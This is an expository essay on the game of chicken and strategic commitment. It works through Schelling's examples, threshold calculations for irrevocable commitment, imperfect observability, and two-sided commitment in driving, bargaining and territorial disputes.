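The American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 gave the Soviet government the last clear chance to avert a collision. American warships took up positions around the island and waited for Soviet merchant ships that were already on their way. The navy could physically have avoided an encounter, but Schelling considers that diplomatically almost impossible after President Kennedy announced the blockade. The Soviet government had about 48 hours to tell its ships whether to seek a collision.

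Moscow could use that time because it could reach the ships by radio. If they had been "beyond recall", in Schelling's words, the blockade would have been preparation for an inevitable clash. With the slower communications of an earlier century, the same order to the same fleet could have led to that clash. The ships turned around or submitted to inspection, and the consequences proved bearable. The Cuban case is good evidence that a real chance to turn back can make a blockade safer, but the blockade alone could not remove the missiles, and the United States was also threatening more violent action.

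### Schelling's chess game with a disaster

In the next chapter of *Arms and Influence*, "The Manipulation of Risk", Schelling changes the rules of chess to show what happens when disaster is uncertain. He adds a fourth possible result, disaster, which both players consider worse than losing.

In the first version, disaster occurs at once if one player's queen and the other player's knight are both across the centre line. Two competent players will never let this happen, since one of them would have to make the fatal move knowingly. But if White gets a knight across first, Black has to keep his queen on his own side, and if Black's queen crosses first, White has to keep his knights on his own side. The player who would cross second has the last clear chance to avert the disaster. As long as he has another legal move, he can make that move instead, and the threat of disaster works exactly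 like an ordinary rule against crossing second.

In the second version, the referee rolls a die when a queen and an opposing knight are both across the line, and disaster occurs only if it shows a one. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again after the next move if both pieces are still across the line. The chance that disaster has occurred is 1/6 (16.7 per cent) after one roll, 1 − (5/6)² (30.6 per cent) after two, and 1 − (5/6)³ (42.1 per cent) after three.

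Now a player may cross second on purpose. Suppose that Black's queen is across and is doing White a lot of damage. White moves his knight across so that Black will withdraw her rather than face more rolls. Give White −1 if he has to put up with the queen, 1 if she withdraws, and −10 for disaster. If the queen can leave immediately and White is sure that she will, he faces one roll. His average payoff is

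5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−10) = −0.83,

which is slightly better than −1. White has a reason to take the risk, although not a very strong one.

But the queen's exit may be blocked. Schelling says White's threat may then be "ineffectual and gratuitously risky". Black can't do what White is trying to frighten him into doing, and the die keeps rolling while both pieces stay where they are.

Even a short delay makes the threat much worse for White. Suppose that Black needs one move to clear a path for his queen and another to withdraw her. The referee rolls when White's knight crosses, again after Black clears the path, and again after White's next move if he leaves the knight in place. By the time Black can withdraw the queen, White has accepted a 42.1 per cent chance of disaster, and his average payoff is −3.63 even if Black withdraws at the first opportunity. If White instead takes the knight back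 after the second roll, he has run a 30.6 per cent risk without driving the queen away, and would have done better never to cross.

Schelling allows that White's move might still force a negotiation, since Black can't move his queen but could offer some other concession in return for the knight's withdrawal. But Schelling adds that Black can refuse to listen. White's knight can presumably go back the way it came, so White, who meant to leave Black with the last clear chance to stop the rolling, is now the only player who can stop it.

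### When chances to turn arrive at random

A driver may also not know when she will next be able to change course. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) analyzes games in which players prepare their actions before a deadline and get chances to revise them at random moments. Only the actions in place at the deadline count. The paper's practical example is the half hour before a stock exchange such as Nasdaq opens, when traders can post, change and withdraw orders. Everyone can see the orders, but a trader may not manage to replace one in time.

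One theorem covers two-player games with two equilibria, where each player prefers a different one. It shows that a long enough revision stage almost always determines which one the players reach. When the payoffs are symmetric, the player with fewer chances to revise gets the equilibrium she prefers. Chicken satisfies the theorem's conditions, so a driver can gain an advantage without throwing away her steering wheel if she can turn it less often than her opponent can turn his.

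To see why, suppose that both drivers are currently set to go straight. A gets a chance to revise *a* times a minute on average, and B gets one *b* times a minute. The chances arrive independently, and *s* minutes remain. A has a chance now. If she switches to swerving, she gets −1. If she holds on, there is a probability of e^(−(a+b)s) that neither driver gets another chance, and then they crash. Otherwise somebody gets one. Assume for the moment that whoever gets it first will swerve. It will be B with probability b/(a+b), which gives A a payoff of 1, and A with probability a/(a+b), which gives her −1. With the payoffs used so far, holding on and swerving are equally good for A when

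e^((a+b)s) = 5.5 + 4.5 × a/b.

If A gets one chance a minute and B gets two, this happens 41 seconds before the deadline. Swapping *a* and *b* gives 53 seconds for B. With between 41 and 53 seconds left, A would still hold on but B would swerve. B can work out in advance that A won't yield before her 41-second mark and that he will want to yield before then, so he gains nothing by holding out earlier. He swerves at his first chance, even if several minutes remain.

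The player who can revise less often is stronger because she may be unable to avert a crash later, and her opponent knows it. Calcagno and colleagues compare this to bargaining, where a party does better if it can commit to a proposal or if failing to agree would hurt it less. Similarly, if both drivers could revise equally often but A minded a crash less than B, A would be stronger.

Besides a difference in the rates, these results require that each player can see what the other has prepared. Otherwise the revision stage has no effect, and the players are back in the original game with all its equilibria. Their chances to revise must also come at different times, because players who always revised together could keep repeating any equilibrium of the original game.

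The drivers also need enough time to get a chance to swerve. If they start on a collision course 5 minutes before the deadline, B will almost certainly get a chance, and they crash about once in 44,000 games. If they start 30 seconds before the deadline, both are already willing to swerve, but in 22% of games neither gets a chance.

In the model, both players know how often the other can revise. Suppose A believes B gets two chances a minute when he really gets one every ten minutes. She sees him heading straight for her with 5 minutes left and keeps going straight until her 41-second mark, expecting him to turn. Even if B swerves at his first chance, they crash about 31% of the time.

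## How much doubt makes commitment a mistake

A is deciding whether to throw away her steering wheel while she still has time. Let q be the chance that B will go straight whether or not A commits. If q is zero, committing can't hurt A. Von Stengel and Zamir showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that a player who commits first, in full view of the other, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both choose at the same time.

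### The threshold

If A throws out the wheel, she wins with chance 1 − q and crashes with chance q. Her average payoff is

(1 − q)T + qP = 1 − 11q.

Suppose that if she keeps the wheel and watches B, they both swerve when he is flexible, and she swerves alone when he is locked. Her average is then

(1 − q)R + qS = −q.

Commitment is better only if

q < (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)) = 1/(1 + 9) = 10 per cent.

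By committing, she gains T − R against a flexible driver and loses S − P against a locked one. She is risking 9 points to gain 1, so commitment is a mistake if the chance that B is locked exceeds 10 per cent. If a crash loses her 100 points, that threshold falls to 1 per cent, and if it loses her 1,000, to 0.1 per cent.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, used a similar calculation for nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which grew out of a talk he gave in 1960. Each superpower could strike or wait, and he asked what probability of an American strike would make Soviet leaders indifferent between striking and waiting.

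The threshold equals B's chance of going straight in the mixed equilibrium because both calculations compare going straight with swerving, and the two are worth the same to A when B goes straight 1 time in 10. But the 1 in 10 in the mixed equilibrium includes flexible drivers who go straight because they hope A will swerve. These drivers would swerve if they saw her throw out her steering wheel, so they don't count towards q.

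A could easily confuse the chance that B will go straight if she does nothing with the chance that he is locked. Suppose she puts the first at 50 per cent and the second at only 4 per cent. She then averages −0.5 if she swerves and 0.56 if she throws out the wheel. B's aggressive driving is a good reason for her to commit if he is bluffing, but she should swerve if he can't stop.

### What A would do otherwise

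The 10 per cent threshold is based on A getting 0 against a flexible driver if she doesn't commit. If B knows that she will swerve, he'll go straight, and she'll get −1 whether he is flexible or locked. Committing is then better if 1 − 11q is more than −1, so the threshold is 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

More generally, let V be what A would get from a flexible driver without committing. If she would still get S from a locked one, the threshold is

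(T − V) / ((T − V) + (S − P)).

| A's alternative against a flexible driver | V | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| Certain surrender | −1 | 18.2 per cent |
| Both swerve, or they toss a coin | 0 | 10 per cent |
| She wins three times in four and yields otherwise | 0.5 | 5.3 per cent |
| He yields anyway | 1 | 0 |

A driver who would win anyway, such as one whom everyone already fears, gains nothing from throwing out her wheel, so even a tiny chance that B is locked makes doing so a mistake.

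If the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, the threshold is 10 per cent again. When q is lower, a flexible B goes straight just often enough to bring the total chance of B going straight up to 10 per cent, so A averages −0.1 whatever q is. Committing gives her 1 − 11q, which is more than −0.1 when q is below 10 per cent.

How much A loses by surrendering also matters. If she lost 5 points instead of 1 by swerving alone, and her only alternative to commitment was certain surrender, she should commit whenever q was below 6/11, or about 55 per cent, so she could be right to commit at worse than even odds of winning. But this makes it easy to justify a reckless commitment by exaggerating the harm of conceding or overlooking a compromise. With the original payoffs, a driver who wrongly thinks surrender is her only alternative will accept nearly twice as much risk as she should.

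### Inability and default behaviour

B may still swerve even if he can't respond to A's commitment. If he can't see the commitment, he does whatever he would have done without it. So q is the chance that he can't respond multiplied by the chance that he would have gone straight anyway.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that B isn't watching, and that when he isn't, he goes straight 1 time in 10. Then q is 3 per cent, and A averages 0.67 by committing. If there is instead a 30 per cent chance that his steering has jammed with the wheels pointing straight ahead, q is 30 per cent, and she averages −2.3 by committing and −0.3 by keeping her wheel. B is equally likely to be unable to respond in both cases, but commitment is a mistake only in the second.

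If B's default is to go straight half the time, A can accept a 20 per cent chance that he is unable to respond. If his default is always to go straight, she can accept only 10 per cent. If he always swerves unless he sees a reason not to, she doesn't need to worry about whether he can respond. The American bombers that turned back unless ordered to attack had a safe default of this kind.

When several things could go wrong, A has to multiply the probability of each by the chance that B would then go straight, and add the results. If there is a 20 per cent chance that B isn't watching, in which case he would go straight 1 time in 10, and a separate 5 per cent chance that his steering has jammed, q is 2 + 5 = 7 per cent. She should commit, though her average payoff is only 0.23.

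The same method refines the estimate that an opponent who must meet five requirements will fail about 23 times in 100. If every failure meant going straight, q would be more than twice the 10 per cent threshold. If only a third of failures did, q would be about 7.5 per cent, which is below it. If A doesn't know what the opponent does by default after a failure, the safe assumption is that it always goes straight. Each requirement then needs a 97.9 per cent chance of being met to bring q down to the threshold. If a crash means a loss of 100, the threshold is lower and each requirement needs a 99.8 per cent chance.

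B's default often depends on what he expects of A. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) describes an earlier model in which attackers who can't observe a defender well partly assume that all the defender's options are equally likely. If B reasoned like this, he would swerve, because a 50 per cent chance that A goes straight is far more than he can accept. But if he relied on A's reputation, and she had always swerved before, he would go straight. An A who has always swerved therefore needs to be especially sure that B sees her commit.

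### When B may misread what he sees

B may also watch A carefully and still be wrong about whether she has a steering wheel. Suppose he gets it right 99 times in 100 and always acts on what he sees. He then misses a real commitment 1 time in 100. If nothing else can go wrong, q is 1 per cent and A averages 0.89, so a little noise does little harm under these assumptions.

The economist Kyle Bagwell reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight amount of noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain his argument with a game very like his own example. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower then receives a signal of her choice and chooses S or C himself. These are their payoffs in Deutschmarks, with the leader's first:

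| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always wants to match the leader. If he sees her choice perfectly, she should choose S, he will match it, and she will get 4.80. If he can't see it at all, she does better with C whatever he does, so they both choose C and she gets 3.20.

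Now suppose the signal is wrong 1 time in 100. If the follower is certain that the leader will choose C, he treats a signal of S as an error and chooses C anyway. She can't persuade him otherwise, so she chooses C. If he is certain that she will choose S, he again ignores the signal, and she can switch to C and get 6.40. He would then be wrong, so this isn't an equilibrium. Both choosing C is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

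In chicken, only half of this argument works. If B is certain that A will go straight, he swerves whatever he sees, and A has no reason to exploit this by swerving too, because that would lower her payoff from 1 to 0. So A's win remains an equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) proves a general version of this. Outside special cases with ties, if a leader's best commitment is to play one action with certainty, then that action and the follower's best response form an equilibrium of the game without commitment. In chicken, commitment is useful because it selects the equilibrium that A prefers.

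If B might misperceive A's move, A can lose this power to select the outcome. Suppose B is certain that A will swerve. Even if he sees her throw her steering wheel out of the window, he can conclude that he misperceived it and keep going. A knows this, so she keeps the wheel and swerves. Each is responding correctly to the other, and A loses because she can't change B's belief.

But B should drive straight on after seeing the wheel go only if he was almost certain beforehand that it would not. By Bayes' rule, if his eyes are right 99 times in 100, he should swerve unless he had put the chance of the wheel going below 1 in 892. If his eyes are right only 90 times in 100, the figure is 1 in 82. These numbers are small because B needs only a 10 per cent chance that the wheel is really gone to make swerving worthwhile. If the loss from a crash is 100, he needs only a 1 per cent chance, and with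 99 per cent accuracy he can dismiss what he sees only if he had put the chance below about 1 in 9,800.

This makes Bagwell's result much less threatening in chicken than it first appears. If B knows that even 1 driver in 500 is suicidal, and he observes with 99 per cent accuracy, he can't rule out that A is one of them, so he should swerve. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* reconsiders Bagwell's problem for leaders who know something about themselves that their followers don't, and a secret willingness to crash would be an example.

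The kind of mistake B can make also matters. Suppose he sometimes fails to see A throw out her steering wheel but never imagines seeing it. Then whenever he sees it, he knows she has committed and has to swerve, whatever he expected beforehand. If he goes straight when he sees nothing, A does better to commit than to surrender as long as he misses fewer than 2 commitments in 11. She is therefore better off with an unmistakable signal that sometimes fails to reach him than with a subtle one that always reaches him but could be something else.

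### Mixed strategies and the laboratory

Bagwell's critics noted that he emphasized equilibria without randomization. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the result with perfect observation. In the mixed equilibrium of Huck and Müller's version with 1 per cent noise, the leader chooses S 99 per cent of the time. The follower always chooses S after a signal of S, and about 49 per cent of the time after a signal of C.

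This works because the leader chooses C so rarely that a signal of C is as likely to be wrong as right. When the follower gets that signal, he is therefore indifferent between his two actions, and by choosing S about half the time he makes the leader indifferent too. She averages about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory for choosing between equilibria, and it selects this one.

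In chicken, A doesn't need to randomize to keep her favourable equilibrium, so the theory of selection is the more relevant part of their reply. If the same reasoning carries over, rational drivers should expect the first mover to win despite a little noise. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) found that, with typical payoffs, games with small noise always have equilibria close to at least one of the subgame-perfect outcomes without noise. A's win is the only such outcome when she moves first, so an equilibrium close to it survives small noise, but the result doesn't rule out other equilibria in which she loses.

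Huck and Müller tested the theories on 120 economics students in Berlin, divided equally among versions with perfect signals, 1 per cent noise and 10 per cent noise. In the noisy versions, each leader wrote her choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. She then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn, which determined whether the signal written on the outside would be correct. Followers chose before opening the envelope. Everyone played five rounds, each with a different partner.

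With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 per cent noise, the number choosing S rose from 7 in the first round to 14 in the last. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10 per cent noise, and 9 of the 11 leaders chose S in each of the last three. Followers who saw a signal of S rejected it only 16 times out of 212. They mostly treated the signal as if it were the leader's actual choice, and the leaders learned to rely on this.

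This is good evidence that ordinary people don't dismiss signals the way Bagwell's equilibrium requires. It is weaker evidence about chicken, because a leader whose follower resisted lost a few Deutschmarks and had several more rounds to learn, while drivers in chicken may not get a second round. But a driver who wrongly dismisses a signal loses far more than one who wrongly believes it, which should make B even more likely to swerve than these students were to match.

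In the version without noise, followers who knew for certain that the leader had chosen S still refused to match her in 8 of 77 cases (10.4 per cent), although each refusal cost them 1.60 marks. Huck and Müller attribute some of this to a wish to punish leaders for taking the larger share. If drivers resisted A's commitment at the same rate, q would be slightly above 10 per cent even if they could see and steer perfectly. They would presumably resist less often, because a head-on collision would hurt them far more than losing 1.60 marks.

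### Looking, and knowing who went first

B may also decide not to look. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games, if observing the leader's action reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. If B is certain that A will swerve, he won't accept even a small loss to check, so he won't see her throw out the wheel. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are boundedly rational, for example if they make mistakes more often when the mistakes do less harm to their payoffs. B then has some real doubt about what A will do, so looking is worth a small loss.

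Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, reaches a more favourable result: when the second player can pay for a more precise signal, the contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. So commitment needn't lose its value when the opponent has to pay for information, but A should still worry about an opponent who thinks he already knows what she'll do.

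Penta (2021) studies players who may be unsure whether their actions are observable. He finds that, in a class of games that includes several well-known kinds of coordination game, reasoning about each other's rationality almost always leads to player 1's favourite equilibrium if everyone knows that player 1 can't observe player 2's action (for instance, because player 1 moves earlier). If this applies to chicken, being known to choose first would help A even when B might not see her choice. Bagwell (2024), in *Who's on First?*, considers players who are also unsure of the order of moves. One of his examples is the "battle of the sexes", which, like chicken, has two equilibria that the players rank in opposite orders. In equilibria without randomization, a player got no benefit from becoming more likely to move first. In mixed equilibria, her payoff depended on the order, but moving first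 was not always an advantage.

### Partial and hidden commitments

A may wonder whether she could reduce the risk by committing only partly. Suppose that she visibly lets a machine decide, so that she goes straight with chance x and swerves otherwise. A flexible B swerves if x is above 1/10. A's average payoff is

−q + x(1 − 10q).

If q is below 10 per cent, this is highest when x is 1. If q is above 10 per cent, she would do better not to use the machine at all. A smaller x makes a crash less likely but reduces her gain against flexible drivers in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 10 per cent.

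A partial commitment is also harder to demonstrate. Muthukumar and Sahai consider a follower who estimates a leader's strategy from a limited number of her past actions. They show that she can get much less than she expected, even after many observations, if her ideal strategy is a mixture on the boundary where the follower would change his response. In one of their examples, she should get 1/2 but gets 0 on average, because half the time the follower's estimate falls on the wrong side of the boundary. They propose that she move slightly away from the boundary, giving up some of the ideal payoff to make his response more reliable.

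Chicken has such a boundary at 1/10. If A goes straight 12 per cent of the time and B has seen her last ten games, there is a 28 per cent chance that he has seen only swerves and will conclude that she always swerves. A leader who always takes the same action avoids this problem, because any games B observes would lead him to the same response.

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) examines commitments that outsiders can see only in part, such as a security force with both visible and hidden guards. The defender can build a reputation for how she uses the visible guards, but others will expect her to use the hidden ones however suits her best. In one of the paper's games, the leader gets 6.5 if the follower can distinguish all her actions, 3.5 if he can distinguish only some, and 2 if he can't distinguish any. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and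 Vigier) shows that a leader can do worse under some restrictions on her commitments than if both players had moved at once.

For A, the hidden part might be a spare steering wheel under the seat. She has no use for a spare if she is sure that B will swerve, but if there is any chance that he is locked, she would like to have one because it could save her life. B can work this out, so if he can't see under the seat, he'll suspect that she has a spare and may refuse to yield. Her doubt about B therefore makes it harder for her to convince him that she can't swerve.

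### Uncertain payoffs, uncertain odds and a way back

A can use the threshold only if her commitment is fully irreversible and she knows the payoffs and q, neither of which she is likely to know exactly. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists binding oneself irrevocably among the ways to make a threat plausible, but concludes that successful blackmail is an art, because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

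If A is unsure how bad a crash would be, she should average the possible losses before working out the threshold. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the loss would be 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it would be 1,000, the average loss is 109 and the threshold is 1/109, or about 0.9 per cent. If she averaged the two thresholds instead, she would get about 9 per cent and accept roughly ten times as much risk as she should.

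Uncertainty about q is simpler in principle. If A thinks q is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 30 per cent, she should treat it as 16 per cent and keep her wheel, at least until she can learn more by watching B. But she may have no good basis for these figures. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that in very ambiguous situations many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. A driver who does this will commit less often than she would if she followed the formula.

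Past experience can help show that q is low, but A needs a lot of it when a crash would be severe. If she knows of 29 similar drivers who all swerved when someone committed against them, she can be about 95 per cent confident that q is below 10 per cent. To be equally confident that q is below 1 per cent, she needs 299 drivers who all swerved, and for 0.1 per cent she needs nearly 3,000. Governments have had far fewer nuclear crises than that to learn from.

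Irreversibility is the only assumption A might do better to relax. Suppose she throws out the wheel but keeps an emergency brake that would get her out of B's way at the last moment half the time, and B knows this. If he holds out, he averages −4.5, so a flexible B still swerves. If he is locked, A now loses 5.5 on average instead of 10, and her threshold rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. Unlike the machine that decides in advance whether she goes straight, the brake reduces her losses against locked drivers without reducing her wins against flexible ones. But if the brake is too reliable, even a flexible B will hold out. If it works 9 times in 10, he averages −0.1 by holding out, which is better than the −1 he gets by swerving.

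## When both sides commit

So far B has only responded to A's commitment. But, as Kahn noted, B may have the same idea and throw out his own wheel before he sees A throw out hers.

### The same game, one stage earlier

Suppose each driver must choose whether to throw out the steering wheel or wait, without seeing the other's choice. If only one commits, the other then sees it and swerves. If both commit, they crash. If both wait, they can still steer, and we assume for now that both swerve.

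| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A commits** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is the payoff table for chicken, with waiting in place of swerving and committing in place of going straight. It therefore has the same three equilibria, including the mixed one, in which each driver commits 1 time in 10. If only one driver throws out the wheel, the other yields, but the drivers still have to settle which of them will commit.

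The tactic can even make both drivers worse off. Suppose that if both drivers wait, they play the original game's mixed equilibrium, which gives them −0.1 each instead of 0. Waiting is then less attractive, so each commits about 10.9 per cent of the time. They crash in almost 2 per cent of games, and their average payoff falls to about −0.2. With ten successive chances to commit, the crash rate is about 8 per cent and the average payoff about −0.8. As the number of chances grows, the crash rate approaches 10 per cent and the average payoff approaches −1, which either driver could have had by swerving at the start.

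*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) studies players who can give up some of their actions over several rounds, with a small loss of payoff each time. If A commits to a single action, B does better to keep his options open and respond, since committing too would bring him a small loss and no gain. In two-by-two games like this one, at most one player therefore commits. But the paper considers only equilibria in which nobody randomizes over commitments, so each player correctly expects what the other will do. The result doesn't cover two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment because they failed to predict each other's choices.

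Players in their model can also "commit to not commit", giving up the power to make later commitments. In some games where both players prefer the same equilibrium, this helps them reach it. It would be a poor move in chicken, because if A visibly welded her wheel to the steering column, she could no longer throw it out, and B could safely throw out his.

### When either driver may be helpless

Now suppose each driver is helpless with probability q, independently of the other, and nobody can tell in advance which drivers are helpless. A helpless driver goes straight. A flexible driver can commit or wait. If she waits, she sees in time whether her opponent is locked, and swerves if he is.

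If flexible drivers commit with probability c, the total chance that an opponent is locked is

h = q + (1 − q)c.

A flexible driver is indifferent between committing and waiting when h is 10 per cent, the same threshold as when only A can commit, so

c = (0.1 − q) / (1 − q).

| Chance of being helpless (q) | Flexible driver commits | Each driver goes straight | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
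| 4 per cent | 6.25 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 2.2 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | never | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 20 per cent | never | 20 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 30 per cent | never | 30 per cent | 9 per cent |

Until q reaches 10 per cent, a larger share of helpless drivers doesn't cause more crashes, because flexible drivers commit less often. Above 10 per cent, nobody commits deliberately, so a crash happens only if both drivers are helpless, which has probability q².

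If mechanics repaired enough cars to cut q from 9 per cent to 1 per cent, the crash rate would stay at 1 per cent, because drivers would respond by committing more often. Each driver's average payoff would also stay at −0.1. Repairs reduce crashes only while q is above 10 per cent.

The result holds only if both drivers know q. If q is 8 per cent but both drivers think it is zero, flexible drivers commit 10 per cent of the time, each driver goes straight 17.2 per cent of the time, and the crash rate is about 3 per cent. Each driver's inability to swerve must also be independent of the other's. If ice on the road disables both at once, they crash at least as often as there is ice.

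The crash rate would be higher than q² if waiting drivers sometimes failed to respond. Suppose q is 20 per cent and a flexible driver fails to respond to a locked opponent 1 time in 10 and goes straight. The crash rate then rises from 4 per cent to 7.2 per cent, although nobody commits on purpose.

Finally, the drivers might follow a custom instead of randomizing. If everyone expects A to commit and B to wait, they never crash when q is zero. When q is positive, they crash whenever B cannot swerve, because A throws out her wheel in every game. With q at 5 per cent, this custom produces five times as many crashes as the mixed equilibrium. A still follows it, because she averages 0.45 by committing and would average −0.05 by waiting.

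### Bargainers whose commitments can fail

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, trace the two-sided problem to Schelling's story about two people haggling over the price of a house. If each knows the other's limit, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. Schelling then has them bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other person doesn't know about it until it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale, even though there were prices both would have accepted.

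Commitments in bargaining can also turn out weaker than they looked. A union leader may promise her members a 10 per cent pay rise and find out only later how angry they would be if she accepted less. Vincent Crawford modelled this kind of uncertainty in 1982. As Dutta (2010) describes it in *On the Limits of Disagreement*, two bargainers choose simultaneously whether to attempt a commitment. If their demands are incompatible, each then learns what penalty they would face for backing down. A bargainer may attempt a commitment hoping that her own penalty will be high and her opponent's low, so that he gives way. If both penalties are high, they reach no deal. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Crawford's model typically has several equilibria, so it doesn't settle how often this will happen.

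In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a more precise result by assuming that an attempt to commit slightly lowers a side's payoff and succeeds with a known probability s. If s is less than 1 and the loss of payoff is small enough, there is only one equilibrium, in which both sides attempt the most aggressive commitment they can and the probability of conflict is s².

Suppose that A and B are dividing $100. A bargainer who alone succeeds in committing gets practically all of it. If neither succeeds, they split it equally, and if both succeed, they get nothing. When each attempt succeeds 9 times in 10, these are their average payoffs in dollars, before the cost of trying:

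| | B makes no attempt | B attempts commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no attempt** | 50, 50 | 5, 95 |
| **A attempts commitment** | 95, 5 | 9.50, 9.50 |

A does better to attempt a commitment whatever B does, and so does B. If B tries, A gains by trying too, because his attempt might fail while hers succeeds. If both succeed, she gets nothing, but she would have got practically nothing by conceding to him. Both therefore try, fail to agree 81 per cent of the time, and average $9.50 each instead of $50, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma rather than a game of chicken.

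More reliable commitments make agreement rarer. When s is 50 per cent, the bargainers fail to agree a quarter of the time, and when it is 99 per cent, they fail about 98 per cent of the time. But if commitments never fail, two peaceful outcomes become possible, in each of which one player commits and takes everything. If that player is B, A knows that B's attempt will succeed, so she doesn't pay to make her own. A third equilibrium, in which conflict is likely, also remains possible. In the $100 example, if an attempt costs $1, each bargainer then makes one 98 per cent of the time, and they fail to agree in 96 per cent of cases.

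The result doesn't carry over directly to two drivers, because they lose much more by crashing than by swerving. Suppose each driver's attempt to pull off the wheel succeeds with probability s, and B is going to try. A averages −s if she doesn't try and −10s² if she does, so trying is better only when s is below 10 per cent. If s is 90 per cent, A averages −0.9 if she doesn't try and −8.1 if she does.

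The timing of the attempts matters too. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen's result shows that attempts by both sides may be unavoidable when bargainers can try to commit only before negotiations start. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's later *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments wear off at random and an uncommitted bargainer can make a new one. Both sides start with incompatible commitments but reach agreement once one has worn off, so the deal is delayed rather than lost. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms are. A strike can last until one side's resolve weakens, but two cars 600 metres apart have only a few seconds before they collide.

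### Demands that grow with the danger

In chicken, the only possible demand is that B leave the lane. A bargainer can choose what to demand, and the worse a conflict would be, the more the other side will give up to avoid it. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows why this difference matters when both sides can commit.

Two countries each hold part of a disputed territory. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to order its army across the line to take a larger share, and neither can revoke the order. If only one country advances, the other must either concede or fight. If both advance, they fight.

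Baliga and Sjöström compare such advances to the Soviet occupation of Eastern Europe after 1945, which the West conceded. Nikita Khrushchev reasoned the same way about Berlin. He told an American visitor that the city wasn't worth a war to the United States. When someone asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

A country that advances alone does best to claim the largest share its rival will concede. Suppose the countries are equally strong, and give the whole territory a value of 1. A country that responds to an advance by fighting wins everything with probability ½ − θ, where θ is the military advantage of moving first, and pays a cost φ for the conflict. It concedes if what it would have left is worth at least

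½ − θ − φ.

As φ rises, it will settle for less. Once φ + θ reaches ½, it would rather give up everything than fight.

A higher cost of conflict therefore makes advancing worse for a country whose rival also advances, but lets a country that advances alone take more. For evenly matched countries, Baliga and Sjöström prove that a rise in φ makes conflict more likely when φ + θ is below ½ and less likely when it is above ½. In the drivers' mixed equilibrium, by contrast, making a crash worse always makes it less likely, because A can't demand more from B than the lane.

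To see how large the effect might be, suppose each country starts with half the territory, values any share at its square root, and has a first-mover advantage of 0.1. Each country also has a private loss from advancing, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. (A negative loss means that its leaders gain by advancing, perhaps because voters admire toughness.) The probability of conflict then rises slightly, from 33.7 per cent when φ is 0.1 to 34.8 per cent when it is 0.4, but falls to 21.4 per cent when φ is 1.

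With private costs, the game also has only one equilibrium if each country is uncertain enough about the other, whereas simple chicken has several. Some governments will advance whatever they expect, and others never will. When the game resembles chicken, the possible presence of the first kind makes the more hesitant of the remaining governments hold back, much as helpless drivers make flexible ones commit less often. When conflict does little damage and moving first gives a large advantage, the game no longer resembles chicken, and each side advances because it fears that the other will.

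Baliga and Sjöström use the 1962 war between China and India as an example of both sides committing. From 1958, both countries moved troops into remote, mostly unoccupied mountains that both claimed. Mao Zedong was struggling with the effects of collectivizing agriculture, and Jawaharlal Nehru's critics were attacking him for befriending China while it repressed Tibet. Neither government wanted a war, but Baliga and Sjöström argue that neither could back down once its troops had moved in.

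The troop movements went on for years, so each government had time to see what the other was doing and revise its own policy. Domestic politics may have made changing course very damaging for both governments, in which case seeing each other's moves did them little good.

### Players who have already held firm

*"Locking-in" Effects during a Game of Chicken* (Deutsch and Lewicki, 1970) is an early psychological study of two-sided commitment. It examines players' use of "locking in", an experimental counterpart of throwing away the steering wheel.

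Even without such a device, players can become less willing to back down. The University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere* describes an experiment in which pairs of volunteers chose between backing down and carrying on, for small cash prizes. In a single round of chicken, 37 per cent carried on. In a four-round "escalation" game, where the gap between winning and losing grew each round, 79 per cent carried on in the last round, although its payoffs were the same as in the single-round game.

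Some of this difference probably comes from selection, since only players who hadn't backed down earlier reached the last round. A long stand-off may also make individual players more stubborn. Either way, a driver who has watched her opponent hold firm for three rounds would be unwise to predict what he will do in the fourth from how people play a single round.

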